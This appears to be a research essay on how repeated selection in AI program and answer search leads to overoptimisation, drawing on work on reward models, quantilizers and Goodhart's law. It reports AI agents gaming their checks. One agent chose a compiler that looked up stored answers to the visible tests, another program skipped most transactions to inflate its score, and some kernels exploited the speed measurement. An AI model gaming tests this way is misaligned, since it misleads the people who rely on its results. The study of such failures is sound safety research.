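A reward model can only guide selection as far as its training data allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the average gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With 300,000 comparisons and p at its maximum of 1, the second term is 13.3 nats, and pressure beyond that can't raise the limit. A million parallel samples reach 12.8 nats, just under that value, while a hundred rounds of ten revisions could go ten times further. More data raise the limit very slowly, by only 39% when going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million.

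The theory assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so a comparison gives no information about similar answers. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, so their limit could be higher. The formula also doesn't cover scores that come from running a program.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest true reward that best-of-n reaches depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and up to 8,192 draws per question. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, this peak rose roughly with √(ln M), as predicted (R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model). A plain logarithm fit that model's results almost as well, with an R² of 0.990. The draws stop at 8 nats, so the experiment gives little evidence about the much larger distances that iterated search might cover.

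### A limit on the size of the pool

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit from random scoring errors. Suppose a pool contains one right candidate that is better by Δ than the n − 1 wrong ones, and the scorer adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ to each candidate's score.

The largest error among the wrong candidates grows in the same way as the best of n − 1 normal draws, so the best-looking wrong candidate gets a bonus of about

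σ · √(2 ln(n − 1)).

The right candidate is a single draw, so its average bonus is zero. It stays ahead on average only if Δ is larger than the bonus of its best-looking rival. Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²)).

| Quality gap divided by noise (Δ/σ) | Largest useful pool |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 91 |
| 4 | about 3,000 |
| 5 | about 270,000 |

A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a far larger pool. Dalal and colleagues' model doesn't show that search beyond this limit does worse than taking a single answer, although they expect it to. With a ratio of 3 and 91 candidates, the right one is still selected about 69% of the time, while a random pick would find it one time in 91. Its chances shrink as the pool grows only because the model assumes that every additional candidate is wrong. If the share of right candidates stayed constant,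 a larger pool would keep helping under normally distributed noise, because right candidates would make up more and more of the top scores. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a single right candidate is the worst case, but it may reasonably describe hill climbing late in a run, when the current program is good and nearly every revision is worse.

One study tested beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. A beam of width k kept k partial answers at each step and extended each in k ways, so a width of four meant choosing among 16 candidates. The study scored candidates either by perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, or with a network trained to judge whether a step of reasoning is correct.

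| Model | Perplexity: one answer → width 4 | Trained scorer: one answer → width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

The top two candidates often had nearly equal perplexity scores. In biology, the scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of the choices, and in one case the search rejected a correct line of reasoning by a margin of 0.009.

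The results clearly favour the trained scorer, but they don't test the formula's numbers, because Dalal and colleagues didn't measure the quality gap or the noise. The two drops under perplexity, 5.4 and 3.9 points, are only about one and a half times their standard errors at width 4 (3.4 and 2.7 points), so chance could explain either. With the trained scorer, all three models did best at the largest width tested, so the experiment never reached a point where a wider beam did harm. It also compared beam search only with a single answer, not with parallel samples that used the same amount of compute.

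### What repeated selection adds

When a search selects repeatedly, errors build up only if later rounds inherit them. Flaws in a program carry over, because a revision of a program that leaves out parcels will usually leave them out too. A lucky measurement doesn't carry over if the search rescores each program, but a search that keeps the lucky score may reject better revisions and stall.

Suppose each round picks the highest-scoring of ten revisions, and the revisions vary equally in quality and in inherited error. Under the normal model, quality and error then grow by the same amount every round, so the program keeps improving even as its score becomes more inflated. But real improvements tend to run out. If the revisions' standard deviation in quality falls to a tenth of their standard deviation in error, only 1% of each further gain in score is real, so the score can keep rising almost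 entirely through error.

Iteration also makes some exploits easier to reach. If an exploit takes several changes and each one raises the score, an iterated search can accumulate them one at a time. Parallel sampling may be just as likely to find an exploit that takes only one change, but an iterated search that finds one then uses it as a parent for later candidates.

### Essays, software and GPU kernels

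*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which the same language model acted as author and judge for only five rounds. The author rewrote college application essays using the judge's scores and comments, and three people rated each version by the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores stayed high while the human scores fell in the last round. When GPT-3.5 rated the essays without the earlier exchange in context, its scores were close to the human ones, so the gap came from the exchange and not just from using a model as judge. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge had different amounts of the history in context. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising by the end.

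Each new essay replaced the last one whatever its score, so the experiment shows what repeated feedback can do without a step that keeps the best version. The main experiments also did not compare repeated feedback with independent rewrites.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied longer searches by coding agents, systems in which a language model writes files and runs tests. The 30 tasks range from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together, as the task description required. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates.

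Nearly all the agents passed almost all of the visible tests. The gap between their visible and hidden test results depended on the combination of agent and search method, and no method was consistently safer than the others. Linear search always revises the latest version, Autoresearch revises the best version so far, and AIDE searches a tree of versions. With Claude Code, all three had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. With Codex, AIDE did best on the hidden tests and Autoresearch had the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. The typical gap grew late in a run under AIDE and Linear but stayed fairly flat under Autoresearch.

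On one task, writing a C compiler, selection clearly made the result worse. AIDE had found a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it chose a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, a program's features worked separately but not together, which may be unfinished work rather than exploitation. A growing gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is overoptimization only if the hidden rate stalls or falls, because the gap can also grow when both rates are rising but the visible one is rising faster.

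The clearest figures on search depth come from an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, which *SpecBench* includes as an appendix. Three models optimised 43 GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. The visible score was how fast each kernel ran on its own, and the hidden measure was how fast a whole neural network trained with that kernel in place. The share of tasks with a visible improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one at step 10, and 57.8 points higher by step 100.

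Some of these kernels exploited the measurement, for example by working only for a narrow range of input sizes. Others may really have been faster but made up too small a part of training to matter. Each step adds both a candidate and a round of selection, and neither study includes a parallel sampling control to separate the two effects. The best of 100 independent kernels might also show a wider gap than the best of ten. The experiments that did compare sampling with iteration at equal cost mostly measured scores rather than this gap, so they don't settle the question either.

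### One exploit, two routes

The transaction-scheduling task that Oved and colleagues used has an independent-sampling control, and it shows how each kind of selection can promote the same exploit. A program had to order 300 database transactions, in three workloads of 100, so that they finished quickly. The checker confirmed that the transactions in a schedule were in a valid order, but it did not check whether any were missing. The winning AdaEvolve program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297. It scored 21,277, while the best program from EvoX, which scheduled every transaction, scored 4,386.

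The first route was extra runs. Oved and colleagues report that two of AdaEvolve's 40 independent runs found the exploit. A researcher with one run would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, and one with three runs about 15%. Running all 40 and keeping the highest-scoring result guaranteed that the exploit would be selected. This is parallel selection, although each of the 40 samples was itself an evolutionary search of 200 iterations.

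The second route was selection within a run. In their comparison by tokens, Oved and colleagues found that in the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

Fresh sampling apparently never found this exploit, since the published ratios imply that the best of 8,000 independent samples scored only about 4,200. That is weak evidence that iteration made the exploit easier to find. AdaEvolve also made 8,000 proposals, and only two of its runs found the flaw. If fresh samples were equally likely to find it, 8,000 of them would still miss it about one time in seven. The model also mattered, because with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs that Oved and colleagues checked scheduled every transaction.

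### When reward hacking declines

Repeated selection can also reduce reward hacking if the score captures more of what people want, as when chicken breeders started selecting for leg health. Zhao and colleagues tried this in *SpecBench* by adding visible tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. When the model in the kernel study reviewed its own search for signs of exploitation after every new best score, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on programming-contest problems.

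*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer decline. The system it describes repeatedly rewrote the code of an agent that itself improves programs. It kept a rewrite only if the new agent's programs did better on evaluations the agent never saw while it worked. Over eight days, it accepted seven of 99 rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested three agents from this lineage on GPU kernels, which had played no part in the selection. In 55% of cases, the original agent's kernels were faster when run alone but not in real training. That rate fell to 39% for the agent accepted at step 47 and 32% for the last one, accepted at step 85. An agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 39% on the same test.

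Each test covered 38 combinations of kernel and network, so the decline amounts to about nine cases, only slightly more than chance might produce. Srikanth and colleagues didn't identify which rewrites caused it. One possible cause is a standing instruction in the final agent's prompts to prefer robust solutions, with a reminder that a hidden evaluation will score the model's work. Choosing between agents by their hidden scores may also have contributed, since an agent would have gained nothing by exploiting its visible score. A second lineage selected on visible scores would test that explanation.

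## Does iteration decide when search becomes extreme?

Few experiments separate the effect of repeated selection from the effect of trying more candidates. The strongest argument that iteration matters, rather than the number of candidates, is a probabilistic one about the worst each kind of search could do.

### A limit of 1,000 and a limit of 10¹⁰⁰

Suppose the warehouse manager worries about programs that delete her stock records, and the base model writes one with probability p. Best-of-n can return such a program only if at least one of its n draws deletes the records, which happens with probability at most n·p. The same argument applies to any set of outputs, so best-of-n can make a set at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, however bad the score is. For a single answer, this limit also follows from Beirami and colleagues' formula, because F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ is at most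 n times F(y) − F⁻(y).

If testers sample ten million fresh programs and none deletes records, they can be 95% confident that p is below about three in ten million. The chance that the best of 1,000 programs deletes records is then at most about three in 10,000.

Suppose a hill climber makes λ revisions per round for t rounds and always keeps the highest-scoring revision. In each round, selection can make any kind of revision at most λ times as likely as it would be under random choice. These factors multiply across rounds, so selection can make any set of final programs at most λᵗ times as likely as they would be without selection. For 1,000 candidates split into 100 rounds of ten, this limit is 10¹⁰⁰. No feasible amount of testing could show that an outcome is rare enough to stay unlikely if selection multiplied its probability by 10¹⁰⁰.

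Selection can use much of this room. Suppose an outcome requires 100 particular choices in a row, and an unselected revision makes each one with probability 1/2. Unselected editing gets all 100 right with probability 8 × 10⁻³¹. If the score rewards each choice, picking the best of ten revisions at each step gets all 100 right 91% of the time. Picking the best of 1,000 outcomes of unselected editing could raise the probability only to 8 × 10⁻²⁸.

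Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, proposed in 2015, use a limit of this kind as a safety measure. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) includes a proof that this makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution.

Abram Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) describes a scheme that repeats such selections, with the systems chosen in one round supplying the trusted distribution and the scoring rule for the next. If a catastrophe has a probability below c in the trusted distribution, a single selection has a risk of at most c/q. This limit on risk rises each round until there is no limit, and Demski concludes that "iteration increases risk arbitrarily".

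### When the guarantee runs out

A limit of 10¹⁰⁰ is the most that selection could multiply the probability of harm, and the actual increase may be far smaller. No probability can exceed 1, so when the limit on the probability of harm comes out above 1, it rules nothing out. If the manager's score is unrelated to whether a program deletes records, such programs are exactly as common after a thousand rounds of selection as they would be after the same editing without selection.

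Carey's experiments also show that a guarantee can be a poor guide to results. He trained agents on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, when the real aim was to move forward without falling. Agents that maximised the score did badly at the real aim on all three tasks, and quantilizers did better. Only one task, a pinball game, met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. Compared with plain imitation of human play, quantilizers did best on the hopping task and somewhat worse on the pinball game.

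Demski suggests that the total risk of repeated selection could stay low if each round produced better scoring rules, because later rounds could catch problems that earlier ones missed. For example, if each round had a tenth of the previous round's risk, the total could never exceed about 1.11 times the first round's risk. He doesn't know how to show that scoring rules would improve fast enough. The idea also offers little help to a program search that uses the same scoring rule throughout.

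Iterated search can have a different kind of guarantee. Suppose the starting program is harmless, and a revision of any harmless program the search could reach introduces record deletion with probability at most c. Then 1,000 revisions introduce it with probability at most 1,000c, whether they come in one round or a hundred. But c is hard to establish. Testing best-of-n only requires sampling the base model's answers to the original request, whereas for hill climbing testers need to know how the model revises programs that nobody has seen yet. So the danger in iteration is that selection can lead to parents that make a harmful revision more likely.

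### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski distinguishes two processes that people call optimisation. A selection process tries out options, scores them and outputs one, so only the final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and every decision along the way matters.

Best-of-n and hill climbing are both forms of selection. Demski's simplest example of selection is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others, which he considers weak because it "allows only one iteration". He describes natural selection as much more powerful because it repeats. His view therefore supports iteration as the deciding factor, at least in explaining how selection becomes strong.

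But he also points out that a good search contains some control. Each evaluation uses computation, so the choice of what to try next matters, as steering does for a missile. He counts local search, which tries only small changes to the current option, as partly control. A language model that reads earlier programs and their scores before writing the next one makes far better-informed changes than random bit flips. Some of the apparent power of repeated selection may therefore come from the model's judgement about what to try. The λᵗ limit does not count this judgement, because unselected editing by the same model already includes whatever the model has learned from its prompt.

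The distinction also matters when an agent acts in the world. An agent that sends emails or moves money can't undo a bad action after seeing its result, so even the candidates it rejects can do harm, whereas a program search that throws away 999 candidates wastes only computation.

### Errors in the score

One rival answer is that whether a search goes wrong depends on the score's errors and hardly at all on the search method. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of its discrepancy from the true goal. If the tail is long, optimising the measure can work against the goal.

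*Whether or Where?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for best-of-n. Ranking all the base model's answers by score and averaging their quality at each percentile gives a curve. The expected quality of the highest-scoring answer depends only on this curve and the number of draws. More draws never lower the expected quality if the curve rises all the way to the top, but they eventually can if it drops near the top.

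If the score were exact, this view would seem to be right, since a search would have no errors to find. When the score is imperfect, the size of the error depends on which programs the search reaches. Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) starts from a score that is accurate on average over a base distribution. Suppose the score overrates fresh programs from that distribution by an average of 0.01 points. It might overrate every program by 0.01, or one program in a million by 10,000. We couldn't distinguish these cases with a few hundred tests, but a strong enough search would behave very differently in each.

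*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) bounds how far best-of-n can fall short of a chosen comparison policy, and the bound includes both influences. One term is roughly proportional to the number of draws times the size of the reward model's error. Another shrinks as more draws cover more of the good answers. Halving the error therefore allows nearly twice as many draws while keeping the first term the same. For iterated search, the error could be multiplied by as much as λᵗ, and then halving it would offset less than one extra round.

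### Proposals that stay close to home

Perhaps the base model keeps a search near familiar solutions, because each candidate is still a plausible output of that model. The per-revision guarantee above is the strongest support for this view. If every revision is ordinary and carries little risk, a hundred rounds add up to a hundred small risks. Gurkan and colleagues also recorded chains of revisions made without selection, and most of the chains kept returning to a few program structures, which suggests that models don't move far from familiar solutions without selection pressure.

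In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn accepts that a model trained on human text and asked once for a good person's plan will usually produce something a good person might do. He thinks this becomes less reliable with many samples, because the best of them may imitate an improbably capable person, or a deceptive AI posing as one.

A commenter on Jermyn's post suggested feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that its idea of good biology research improves gradually. Jermyn replied that a continuous path might avoid a sudden switch from human-like behaviour to something alien, but he didn't find this very comforting, because small steps could still lead from an average human to a dangerous system. The same concern applies to hill climbing, where skipping two awkward parcels is a natural revision to a program that already skips one.

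Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) offers a more formal way to stay close to a trusted distribution. She assumes the score is reliable in the region that distribution covers, and limits the expected hidden penalty over a whole sequence of decisions. She shows that a computer can find the best policy under this limit in polynomial time, but only in a finite model of the environment. A program search would need the probability of each possible lineage, which is much harder to calculate.

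### The landscape

Iteration doesn't help if no revision leads to a better one. Someone could therefore argue that the landscape alone determines whether search becomes extreme. Oved and colleagues come close to this view when they attribute evolution's lead on the Heilbronn problem to the problem itself.

A defender of iteration could answer that a smooth landscape doesn't help best-of-n, because best-of-n never moves from one candidate to its neighbour. The landscape determines how much another round can add, but only an iterated search can make that gain. A smooth landscape can also be unsafe, because every step towards an exploit may raise the score while no series of small improvements leads to a good program.

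### Large parallel budgets

The n-fold limit is reassuring only when n is small compared with 1/p. In a million draws, a failure that occurs once in a million fresh answers has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and a flawed score may then select it. One could therefore argue that parallel sampling is already strong enough to cause trouble and that the much larger limits for iteration are irrelevant.

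That seems right about common and moderately rare failures. It doesn't extend to outcomes that need many unlikely choices at once, because extra draws raise the limit so slowly. Six rounds of ten revisions have the same limit, 10⁶, as a million parallel draws, but use only 60 candidates. Jermyn similarly thinks best-of-n gains so little for the compute it uses that developers would probably do better to train a larger model for longer.

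### Pressure from training

His comparison leads to the more sceptical answer that training has already applied most of the pressure and test-time search adds little. The numbers can appear to support this strongly. For a 1,000-token program and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, if the base model's choices average 0.3 nats of uncertainty per token, its programs are about 11,200 nats away from random text. A hundred rounds of search with ten revisions each add at most 140 nats.

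Two forum posts make similar arguments about other kinds of search. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* compares learning with the outer search that shapes the learner. Pope argues that AI developers already put most of their optimisation into learning and comparatively little into searching over network designs and settings. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) discusses search that might happen inside a trained network. In a comment, Vendrov says a few steps of such search would supply only "a tiny fraction of the optimization pressure". Neither post is about keeping and revising programs after training, so they support the sceptical answer only by analogy. Vendrov also suspects that, at a given level of capability, search is more brittle than control and more likely to fail catastrophically.

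The two distances also have different starting points: random text for the 11,200 nats and the trained model for the 140. Testers study the trained model, so the distance added after training is what can make their tests a poor guide to its behaviour. Training still strongly affects the result, because it sets p. A model that learned to cheat on faulty tests during training may do so on its first attempt, without any search.

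### Three test cases

Three example searches make these answers easier to compare. In the first, a model writes a million independent essays on one topic, and a reward model picks the winner. In the second, a model edits a program that constructs a mathematical object, making ten edits per round for 1,000 rounds. An exact checker verifies that the object is valid and measures its size. In the third, a model revises software, making ten revisions per round for 50 rounds. The score is the share of tests passed, but the test suite has a flaw that a program can exploit.

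The essays have an n-fold limit of 10⁶ and a KL limit of 12.8 nats. For the mathematical search, the limits relative to unselected editing are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and about 1,400 nats, and for the software they are 10⁵⁰ and 70 nats. If each factor really did decide the outcome, we would expect:

| Deciding factor | A million essays | 1,000 rounds, exact checker | 50 rounds, flawed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration | The least extreme result | The most extreme result | An extreme result, perhaps an exploit |
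| Errors in the score | A poor essay if the judge overrates its favourites | A wanted result, however unusual | An exploit once the search finds the flaw |
| Base model | A recognisable kind of essay | A variation on known methods | A familiar shortcut, if any |
| Landscape | No effect, since essays have no neighbours in this search | Progress until edits stop helping | An exploit if the score leads towards it |
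| Parallel budget | Failures as rare as one in a million can win | Enough fresh attempts get equally far | 500 fresh programs find the same exploit |
| Training | A result that depends mostly on the model | A stronger model needs few rounds | A model that has learned to cheat does so early |

The essays are the hardest case for the claim that iteration decides when search becomes extreme. The winning essay may be a one-in-a-million answer, which a few hundred tests of the model would almost certainly miss, so a search can reach an extreme outcome in a single round. The winner may also be a bad essay, and to find out, people would have to rate essays from the very top of the ranking. According to *Whether or Where?*, one pool of rated answers is enough to estimate the winner's expected quality at every budget up to the pool's size. A pool of 1,000 is too small for a budget of a million, because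 the winner of a million almost always comes from the top 0.001% of essays, and a pool of 1,000 contains such an essay only about 1% of the time.

With the exact checker, the two main answers are compatible. The search may go further from unselected editing than any other in the table and can still produce exactly what the mathematicians wanted. They might be disappointed if they also hoped for a construction they could understand, since the checker doesn't measure that. We can make a more precise prediction from the landscape here. If no edit helps after round 40, the other 960 rounds raise the limit from 10⁴⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ without changing the program. To test whether the base model kept the search near known methods, researchers could look for the winning method among fresh attempts.

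In the software case, the prediction depends on how many steps the exploit takes. Suppose a single edit is enough, and it appears in one candidate in 200, whether fresh or revised. Then 500 fresh programs and 50 rounds of ten revisions each produce it 92% of the time, so iteration makes no difference. Now suppose the exploit needs three separate changes, each with a one-in-50 chance, and each raises the share of tests passed. At least one of the 500 fresh programs has all three only about 0.4% of the time. If revisions don't undo earlier changes, the iterated search finds all three within 50 rounds 99.7% of the time.

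Researchers could make this comparison with four kinds of run on the same tasks: 500 fresh programs, 50 rounds of ten revisions, the same rounds with a random revision kept each time, and the same rounds with the flaw in the tests repaired. If the fresh programs exploit the flaw as often as the iterated search does, iteration isn't the cause. If the rounds that keep a random revision also exploit it as often, editing produces the exploit without selection. Repairing the tests should remove this exploit whichever explanation is right, so that run would mainly show whether the search then finds another flaw. Repeating all four with a second base model would show how much the results depend on training.
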